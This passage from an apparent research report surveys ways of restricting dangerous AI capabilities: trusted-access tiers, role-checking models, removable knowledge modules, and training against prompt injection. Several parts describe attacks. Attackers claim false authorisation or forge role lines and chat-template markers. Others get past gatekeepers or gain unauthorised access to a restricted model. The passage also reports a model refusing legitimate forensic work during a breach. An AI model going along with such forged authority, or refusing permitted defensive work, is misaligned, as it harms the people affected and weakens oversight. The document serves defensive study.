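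The model's provider sees only the reseller's account, which mixes requests from many people. If the provider closes the account, the reseller must find another, but its customers keep the same login. ThreatDown notes that the companies handling the site's traffic, payments and AI each see only their own part of the operation. When SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) was published on 19 August, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts.

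Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can close the whole network at once. It can also demand identification from users whose accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who do not comply. These measures make banned accounts harder to replace, but determined operators can recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that was secretly giving virologists in unsupported countries access to its models. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

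Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up, because automated systems would struggle to create passkeys in bulk. The company has not yet seen a passkey used in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but fraudsters have little reason to automate passkey creation while many services still accept passwords. Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with access tokens that expire quickly. A stolen token would then work only briefly, but the software still needs a longer-lived secret to request new tokens, and a thief might steal that too.

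### Permission that nobody checks

Many attackers do not need an elaborate jailbreak. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by the security company Cisco Talos in August 2026, is based on prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Most of the attackers told the model that they had permission or owned the system they were targeting. Calling the work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, was often enough. One user wrote into the assistant's persistent memory that every target was "pre-approved", so the claim did not have to be repeated in each session.

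Talos also describes an operator who was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his website. He replied that they were former users, and the model withdrew its objection, even though the data files' names pointed to other companies.

Models sometimes asked for proof of authorisation, and one attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. The logs come from attackers who carelessly left them behind, so more skilled attackers may work differently. Still, the logs suggest that a provider could stop some misuse by checking claims that models currently accept without proof.

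Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a general way to do this. He starts from questions whose harmfulness depends on who is asking, such as which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. The text alone is not enough to judge whether a request is harmful, because a malicious user can easily invent a good reason for asking.

Under Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what evidence a user needs to access each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce restricted material, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, it can refuse and explain how to get verified. In borderline cases, it can answer and keep a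 more detailed log.

Wybitul argues that verifying users' identities can reduce unnecessary refusals without making users worse off. A provider can ask for verification only when it would otherwise refuse a request, so users can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are.

The same scheme could also restrict knowledge that is currently open. This would hinder the mosaic attacks that Glukhov and colleagues describe, but it would inconvenience honest users. To estimate an upper limit on this burden, Wybitul considers a crude system that requires verification for every question related to pathogens. From Claude usage data, he estimates that this would affect 0.85% of queries. An identity check would cost under $2 per user.

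No experiment has tested the proposal, and it leaves much of the jailbreak problem unsolved. Wybitul calls resistance to jailbreaks "orthogonal" to his problem because jailbreak research doesn't help establish who is asking. But his system asks for a credential only if it recognises the topic, so a user who disguises a question about viruses well enough can get past this check as they would an ordinary filter. He suggests storing restricted knowledge in removable modules inside the model, an idea that was still theoretical when he wrote.

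The claim that users lose nothing also leaves out account theft. If a model refuses a question from everyone, stealing a virologist's login won't help a thief get an answer, but the login becomes worth stealing once the virologist is approved to ask. Wybitul says providers can make verification strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. Given the evidence on stolen and resold accounts, that looks optimistic unless providers also protect accounts after approval.

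The 0.85% figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. A virologist might trigger the check many times a day until verified.

A credential is also weak evidence of purpose. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could help either medicine or weapons development. Several belonged to institutions with access to dangerous viruses, so they might well have held the certificates Wybitul has in mind. In one case, the application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

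Even so, Anthropic concludes, much as Wybitul does, that a classifier alone cannot allow beneficial work while blocking harmful work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. In two of the cases, researchers worked on toxins largely without interference because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic also wants to keep data on how approved people use the model, since a check at sign-up cannot show what they will do later.

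### Daybreak, OpenAI's scheme for security work

OpenAI has built a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of how the tiers differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool for detecting vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. It then refused to run the exploit against a live website, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on a local copy.

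The prompt in that example contains no proof that the user may attack the website. OpenAI's terms limit approved users to systems they own or have permission to test, but vetting a user does not verify permission for each target. A provider could borrow a method from the companies that issue security certificates for websites, which require an applicant to prove control of a site by publishing a particular value on it.

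The successor scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for controlled research on vulnerabilities. This is how OpenAI described access to some of its models in late November 2026:

| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
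| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

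Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it then has to be switched on for the request. OpenAI tells customers to keep it out of any product that outsiders use. These limits apply the principle of least privilege, because the organisation's other traffic keeps the standard safeguards. The switch does little against a thief who controls an approved user's session, because the thief can turn it on too.

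OpenAI has other protections against theft. From June 2026 it required individuals with access to its most capable and permissive cyber models to use logins that resist phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into giving up a password. An organisation could instead declare that its own login system met this standard. For GPT-6 Cyber, the customer's network address must also be on an approved list. A stolen key should then not work from a computer elsewhere, though an intruder inside the customer's network may still be able to use it.

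Even with Red, a commercial contract does not guarantee approval, and customers may not resell access or build it into products for others. These rules are meant to stop an approved organisation from becoming another Kriminal, but they depend on OpenAI noticing when one breaks them.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic uses the same kind of tiered scheme, with a public model, Fable, and a restricted one, Mythos. At the June launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed practically as well as Mythos.

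Anthropic can remove safeguards for one field at a time. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first users of Mythos 5, who were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. For biologists, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. A hacker who stole a biologist's account would then find it of limited use. Anthropic kept the two tiers in its September update. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

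An earlier version shows how such a scheme can fail. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

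The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to keep Anthropic from detecting it. Monitoring may therefore have limited what the group did, although it apparently did not reveal the group's access. The incident did not involve a jailbreak. An intruder has less need of one when safeguards are already loosened for approved users.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had approved about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of people inside them could probably use the model. Approving another company helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more employees, suppliers and computers to target.

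The June 2026 export controls exposed another limit of access control, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time. Checking IDs at sign-up might not have solved this for business customers, since employees of different nationalities may use software that relies on the same API key.

There is some evidence that the tiers help. Of the misuse cases Anthropic describes from December 2025 to August 2026, only one, a distillation attempt, involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it attributes to their not being open to the public. But Anthropic selected these cases from those it detected, and Fable and Mythos 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of August.

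Some attackers moved to other models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up when the safeguards made the results worse, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A scientist planning risky experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that help mostly clerical. Moving a user to a weaker model reduces harm only if that model is much less useful.

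ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertise as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. People can run these models themselves, so no provider can block them by closing an account. Access controls therefore matter most for abilities that freely available models still lack.

### Privacy, exclusion and the choice of whom to trust

Verification links a person's real name to questions they might want to keep private. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends logging methods that reveal less about individuals. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability, including traffic through another company's cloud. It promises to log all staff access to this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

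*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the business research firm Forrester, warns customers that safety monitoring could now make their activity visible to governments. Anthropic has a practical reason for its data retention rule. The banned platform for virologists had used a service with no data retention to hide its users' requests. Monitoring without storing conversations might reduce this conflict, but investigators would have fewer records to review when they discover a new jailbreak.

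Strict schemes also exclude people with good reasons for wanting access. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, though it has made some exceptions, so an independent researcher will usually have to use GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards. Biosafety certificates differ between countries, and in some places a qualified scientist may be unable to get one. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such people, which would help but requires staff who can judge unfamiliar institutions. Fraudsters would also apply the same way.

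*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepts its limits will prevent some legitimate defensive work. Delaying such work can be harmful during an attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which slowed the response. Trusted access could have helped if Hugging Face had already had it. Applying during a breach would probably take too long, so organisations that may need these abilities have to apply in advance.

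Providers have a lot of discretion over who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion seems likely to favour large and well-known organisations. The first companies given access to Mythos Preview included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic says it expands access to Mythos in consultation with the US government, so political considerations could affect which companies and countries can use the best defensive tools.

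Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should be able to choose guardrails that work for it. This would suit a hospital's security team, but a criminal group could also register a company and choose to have none. Someone therefore still has to decide which organisations may choose. For these models, the provider decides, sometimes together with the US government.

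## Can a dangerous capability be locked inside the model?

Access controls limit who can use a dangerous capability, but they usually leave it inside the model everyone else uses. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards could in principle have given an attacker any capability Mythos offered to vetted users.

A developer can try to limit a dangerous capability to authorized users by changing the model itself. The simpler way is to train the model to check each user's permission and withhold the answer from those who lack it. Like ordinary refusal training, this only suppresses the knowledge, so a jailbreak may still bring it out. The developer can instead give ordinary users a version of the model that lacks the knowledge. A jailbreak can then get only what that version can work out from the rest of its training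 or from material the user supplies.

Suppressed and absent knowledge can look the same in conversation. Researchers tell them apart by fine-tuning the model on a small sample of text from the restricted field. If the ability comes back almost immediately, the knowledge was probably still there.

### Models that check the user's role

Much of the research on permission-aware models is about company information, not weapons. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two organisations with 20 roles each and trained models to control access by role. Software put a line such as "Position: CEO" before each question. Two of their designs only granted or denied access, one using small classifiers and the other using language models. In a third design, the language model either answered the question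 or refused.

The best gatekeepers made the right decision about 90% of the time but still granted 19% of unauthorised requests on one dataset and 25% on the other. Models that answered directly were less accurate, at 80% and 85%. The gatekeepers rejected nearly every outsider whose role did not exist in the organisation. They made more mistakes when real employees asked for something outside their role and when role names were garbled.

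In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow access rules for databases, where the correct decision to answer or refuse can be determined exactly. The model had to turn a question into a database query if the user's role allowed access to every table and column the query needed, and refuse otherwise. A refusal score of 1 means the model refused every forbidden request and no permitted one. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.60 when it decided whether to answer and wrote the query in one step. The score rose to 0.87 when a second model checked the query against the access policy.

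Fine-tuning Mistral on the access rules raised its score to 0.93 on databases from the same collection as its training examples, but it scored 0.66 on a different collection. All the designs also got worse as policies got longer. One two-step system fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones.

Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to work out the correct decisions for their test from the policy, which it could do without error. When a rule is this exact, it seems better to let such a program enforce it. They conclude that outside checks remain important when a decision affects sensitive data. The choice is harder for dangerous knowledge, because no program can list every question that calls for it.

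Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train the model to write out its check before it answers. The system prompt contains the user's permission labels. The model first states which permission the question needs, then which ones the user has, and then whether they match. If C_req is the set of labels a request needs and C_u is the user's set, the model should answer only when

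C_req ⊆ C_u.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of users with the right permission, the wrong permission and none. One test used WMDP, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Users with the right permission got correct answers 60–69% of the time, about as often as with ordinary fine-tuning. When users had permission for the wrong field, attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. The attacks included ready-made jailbreaks, persuasive arguments and an automated search for better wording.

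The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was weaker at refusing users with no permission at all. It answered 6.5% of their questions without any attack and 9.1% when the attacker imposed rules on the style of the answer.

The same test included SudoLM, an earlier method that also relies on permission labels in the prompt. SudoLM mostly refused users who had no label, but it barely distinguished one label from another. When given a label for the wrong field, its Qwen version answered every question and its Mistral version answered 98.5%, even without a jailbreak. These figures come from a team promoting a rival method, so SudoLM might do better if its own developers implemented it.

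Li and colleagues also tampered with the written check by inserting a false mismatch for a user who had permission, and the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. The answer therefore seems to depend on the check, as they intended. But an attacker who could get the model to write a false match might unlock an answer the same way, and Li and colleagues do not report testing this. The knowledge must still be in the weights, because the same model answers the same question for a user with the right label.

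### Why the permission has to come from outside the text

A role stated in the prompt is only text, so a user can forge it by typing "Position: CEO". Almheiri and colleagues tested one of their gatekeepers on requests that claimed higher authority, contained a forged position line or told the model to ignore the policy. It resisted 70% of them on average, and 87% after training on similar forgeries.

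A secret key would be harder to guess than a role name, but users could share it, and the model would still have to check whether the prompt contained the right one. It is safer for the application to look up the account's permissions after login and apply them in ordinary code, where nothing the user types can change them.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the permission to alter the model's internal computation. They take sample questions for each of five company departments and average the model's activations under that department's permission. The average serves as an anchor, a reference point for what permitted activity looks like. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations h are from the anchor c_p for that user's permission p. It leaves h alone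 if the distance is small and refuses if the distance is large. In between, it adds the correction

α(c_p − h) − β Σⱼ (c_j − h),

where the sum covers the departments the user may not access. The first term pulls h towards the permitted anchor and the second pushes it away from the forbidden ones, with α and β setting the strengths.

Prompts that impersonated another role succeeded about 90% of the time when the models had only a general instruction. Writing each department's rules into the system prompt cut this to 28–31%. Anchors cut it to 8–10% but increased computing time by 10–25%. Some attacks can still be expected to succeed because the user's wording still influences h and the restricted knowledge is still in the weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody steals credentials, which is optimistic given how often people sell stolen accounts.

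*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) keeps restricted information out of the shared model. Each restricted dataset gets its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the main model. The system loads an adapter only if it is relevant to the question and the user has permission for it. A user without permission therefore cannot get the adapter loaded by making a false claim in the prompt.

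Adapters suit a company's private documents, which the main model has never processed. But a model learns much of its dangerous knowledge from papers and websites during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Li and colleagues had this problem when they tested *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), another method for organisations' data, on public question sets. They trained a separate submodel for each permission, but users without the right one still got many correct answers, presumably because the main model already had the knowledge. To keep dangerous knowledge from ordinary users, a developer has to intervene during pretraining.

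### Confining knowledge during training

The obvious intervention is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Later parts of the report discuss filtering for models that anyone can download. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version for vetted virologists has to train a second model. The model also learns from any dangerous documents that the filter misses.

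In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to collect the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that they can delete. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) for the dangerous topic. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, works on the gradient, which shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts a piece of text better. The method handles the gradient differently depending on the text's label.

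- If the text is labelled dangerous, they set the gradient to zero for all other weights, so only the reserved part learns from it.
- If the text is labelled harmless, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- If the label is missing or uncertain, the whole model learns as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters (weights) on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model.

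The likely reason is that labelled Spanish text soon makes the reserved part better at Spanish than the rest of the model. Unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes the weights that already handle Spanish. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved part, even without masking.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Selective Gradient Masking to remove its knowledge of biology. To test the removal, they fine-tuned the model on biology articles until it did as well on the subject as a model that had never lost it. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a method for making a finished model unlearn a topic, needed only 50. Selective Gradient Masking required about 5% more computation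 to reach a given level of general performance.

Earlier work was less encouraging. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used an older form of gradient masking to isolate passages that a model had memorised. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before deletion, and deletion did more damage the longer the model had been trained. Shilov and colleagues argue that the older form disrupts learning more than necessary because it interferes with the signals passing through the masked part as well as the masked weights. Their comparison supports this, though their models were small too.

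### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several topics at once. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, released the method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), in July 2026.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of neurons. Before training, GRAM adds a small extra group of neurons to every block for each dual-use field. All the groups for virology together form the virology module. If the layer receives h_in, its block produces

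h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the original block, which is always on. The other E's are the added groups, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Training on general text updates the general-purpose weights. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

When the text is about virology, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only part of the time. In the main experiment on real data, Roland and colleagues let them learn from about half of the dual-use batches, although Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen at this point. This share is adjustable. In tests on children's stories,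 raising it improved performance, both in general and in the fields the researchers wanted to keep, but left more of the unwanted knowledge after deletion.

When the model is in use, the provider deletes or switches off the modules that a customer is not cleared for. If ordinary software decides this based on the account's permissions, the prompt cannot turn a module back on.

### What the experiments found

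Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 for virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Even a model that was never trained on any virology text has a ratio well above zero, because general knowledge of English and science helps it predict much of the text.

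In their first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. They also tested adapters, trained on top of a model that had not learned the four topics, and MaxEnt, a method meant to make a finished model unlearn them.

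| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In one sample, the prompt was the start of a story in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

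The last column of the table shows the results of the test for suppressed knowledge, a short round of fine-tuning on 128 passages per topic. Afterward, the MaxEnt model was almost back to normal, so it had still held most of the knowledge. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, which were learning the topics for the first time.

The second experiment used real text and a model with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's performance was again close to that of the filtered models, both on the fields it kept and on those it removed, and it took one training run instead of five.

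In the fine-tuning test, Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about half a million tokens from each removed field and up to 200 passes over them. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge in any of these models, including the filtered ones. A jailbreaker who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, so in that respect the test is harder on the defenses than an ordinary jailbreak.

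Adapters are a simpler technique than GRAM and did about as well in this experiment, but GRAM worked better when several fields were on at once. With all four GRAM modules on, virology performance stayed the same, although training had never used that combination. When adapters were combined, they interfered with one another and performance fell in every field. Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, so a provider could give a biosecurity laboratory virology without cybersecurity, and a security company cybersecurity without virology.

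GRAM also removed knowledge better than filtering and adapters in a test with missing labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, and they ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the fields they were meant to remove. GRAM trained all its modules on the unlabelled text and ended at 0.60 after deletion. Researchers usually treat filtering as the gold standard for removing knowledge.

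That comparison may overstate how well GRAM works, because the missing labels were unrelated to the documents' content. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents whose danger is hard to recognise, and those might not resemble the labelled ones closely enough to end up in the right module. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

Finally, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After the module was removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and fine-tuning restored less of their performance. They ran the experiment only once at each of the two largest sizes.

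This trend is relative, and Roland and colleagues warn that larger models still have more of the removed capability in absolute terms. With their virology modules removed, the 5-billion-parameter model still performs better on virology than the 50-million-parameter model. Someone planning an attack cares about how much the model can help them, not how it compares with a model they cannot use. So even if the trend held at the size of a commercial model, the capability left after deletion could still be dangerous.

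### Where removal falls short

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The GRAM models only continue text. A developer would have to train one further to follow instructions before it could work as an assistant, and nobody yet knows how to do this without disturbing the separation. That training might teach the general weights some of what the modules were supposed to contain. The experiments measure how well the models predict text, so they do not directly show how much a model would help someone with a harmful task or how it would respond to a jailbreak.

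A user can also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting virology papers into the prompt and asking the model to reason from them. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is, and recommend it as one layer of defense among several. A very capable model might also work out the missing facts itself.

In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant argued that removal would still help because the user would have to feed in a lot of text, perhaps millions of tokens, which the provider of a closed model could screen. This argument seems right for a novice who does not know which papers matter. It is less reassuring for an expert who needs help with one difficult step and can describe the rest in a few pages, or for a model that can search the web on its own.

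The hardest limit to overcome may be that some dangerous skills are not separate bodies of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that restricted knowledge is spread so widely through a language model that removing it without damaging general ability is nearly impossible. GRAM partly avoids this problem by controlling where the knowledge goes from the start, and it works reasonably well for virology papers. But Anthropic accepts that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

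Dangerous coding skills look hard to separate from ordinary ones. The GRAM experiment trained its code module only on Lisp and trained the general weights on other programming languages as usual. It trained the cybersecurity module on research papers about security, networks and operating systems. Deleting both modules would leave a model that can read and write most software, and a capable programmer can often find a flaw without having read a paper about it. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do this kind of work. Removing that skill would probably also make the model worse at finding and fixing ordinary bugs, which is much of what customers pay for.

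## Can a model be made to obey only authorised instructions?

When a skill has to stay in the model, developers can still try to control whose instructions the model follows. A user might forge authority by typing "Position: CEO", so developers can mark where each message came from and train the model to respect the marks. They can also use cryptography to check that a message is genuine before the model receives it.

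### How a conversation becomes one sequence

An application sends the provider a list of messages, each with a role. System and developer messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, tool messages contain results from other programs, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies.

Software then applies a chat template, which joins the messages into one sequence of tokens. The template marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. After the last message, the template adds the start of an assistant message, and the model generates its answer by continuing that message.

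The marks are useful only if outsiders cannot write them. Suppose a supplier's email contains the characters that end a message, followed by those that open a system message. If the software converts these characters into special tokens, the model receives the rest of the email as a system message. The server must therefore strip such strings from outside text or encode them as ordinary characters. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Harmony as a library that keeps every message inside its role. A later section covers the bugs that occur when software gets this wrong.

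Even if the software places the marks correctly, an attacker can imitate them. The attacker can also insert a fake answer, so that the original task appears finished, and then add a new instruction. The model has to learn to treat only the real marks as a change of speaker.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results.

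Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the most privileged. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French. Some responses satisfy both instructions, so the model gives one of those. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both, and the model ignores the request. If the user asks for the PIN in French, a model that applied this rule literally would ignore the request for French too. A useful model has to apply the rule to each instruction separately.

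Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this order of priority. They chose simple tasks for which a short program could check whether the model had obeyed the higher-ranking message. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting message, tried it on GPT-5-Mini during training and revised it.

This kind of training can teach a model to refuse whenever it encounters a word like "password". The team therefore added harmless tasks that looked forbidden, such as repeating a password labelled as not confidential in the system message. The model's helpfulness score in sensitive conversations was 0.77 with these tasks and 0.61 without them.

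Training raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The team also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52 versus 33). When the trained model also checked its own answers for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1%. In ordinary conversations, the share of answers judged better than those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66% after training.

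The hierarchy can also help against jailbreaks if a safety rule is in the system message, because a harmful request then conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. With such rules in place, training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though Guo and colleagues had left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because no simple program can grade them. The model still has to recognise the conflict, so a user who disguises a harmful request well enough may get an answer.

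More recent work tries to cover more kinds of conflict. In many training examples, the higher-ranking message only limits how the model may do a task, for instance by banning a word. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds examples in which two messages set incompatible goals. It reports that these examples significantly improve obedience to the hierarchy in realistic use, even if they don't resemble typical requests. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a handful of fixed ranks is too few for agents. In a group chat, for example, administrators, moderators and ordinary members may have different privileges, but a template may label them all as users.

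### Training on planted instructions

Other researchers focus on the boundary between instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a telephone fraud. Early payphones sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone. Phone companies fixed this by separating the two channels.

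StruQ imitates that separation. A front end puts the application's instruction and the outside data into separate parts of the input, marks the parts with reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the outside data. StruQ then fine-tunes a model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, training it to ignore the planted instruction.

Handwritten attacks on the resulting models succeeded less than 2% of the time. On a Llama model, the success rate of an attack that uses another language model to improve its wording fell from 97% to 9%. An attack that uses the target's weights to search for an effective string still succeeded 58% of the time, also down from 97%.

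*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. For an input x with a planted instruction, y₊ is an answer to the real instruction and y₋ is an answer to the planted one. Training minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model in training must stay to the original. Minimising the expression makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, relative to the original model.

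During training, SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

After SecAlign training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 6.2% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, down from 59.8% before training. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start and uses the model's own answers as training examples. It raised task completion to 84.5%, though the gain over the untrained model was specific to this Llama model. Planted instructions succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

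Those attacks were fixed in advance, but attackers who could adapt to Meta-SecAlign still succeeded most of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues trace this partly to the formula above, which keeps the new model's behaviour on x close to the original model's, even though the original tends to obey planted instructions. SecPO replaces π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x_c), where x_c is the same input without the planted instruction. The trainers have x_c because they planted the instruction themselves.

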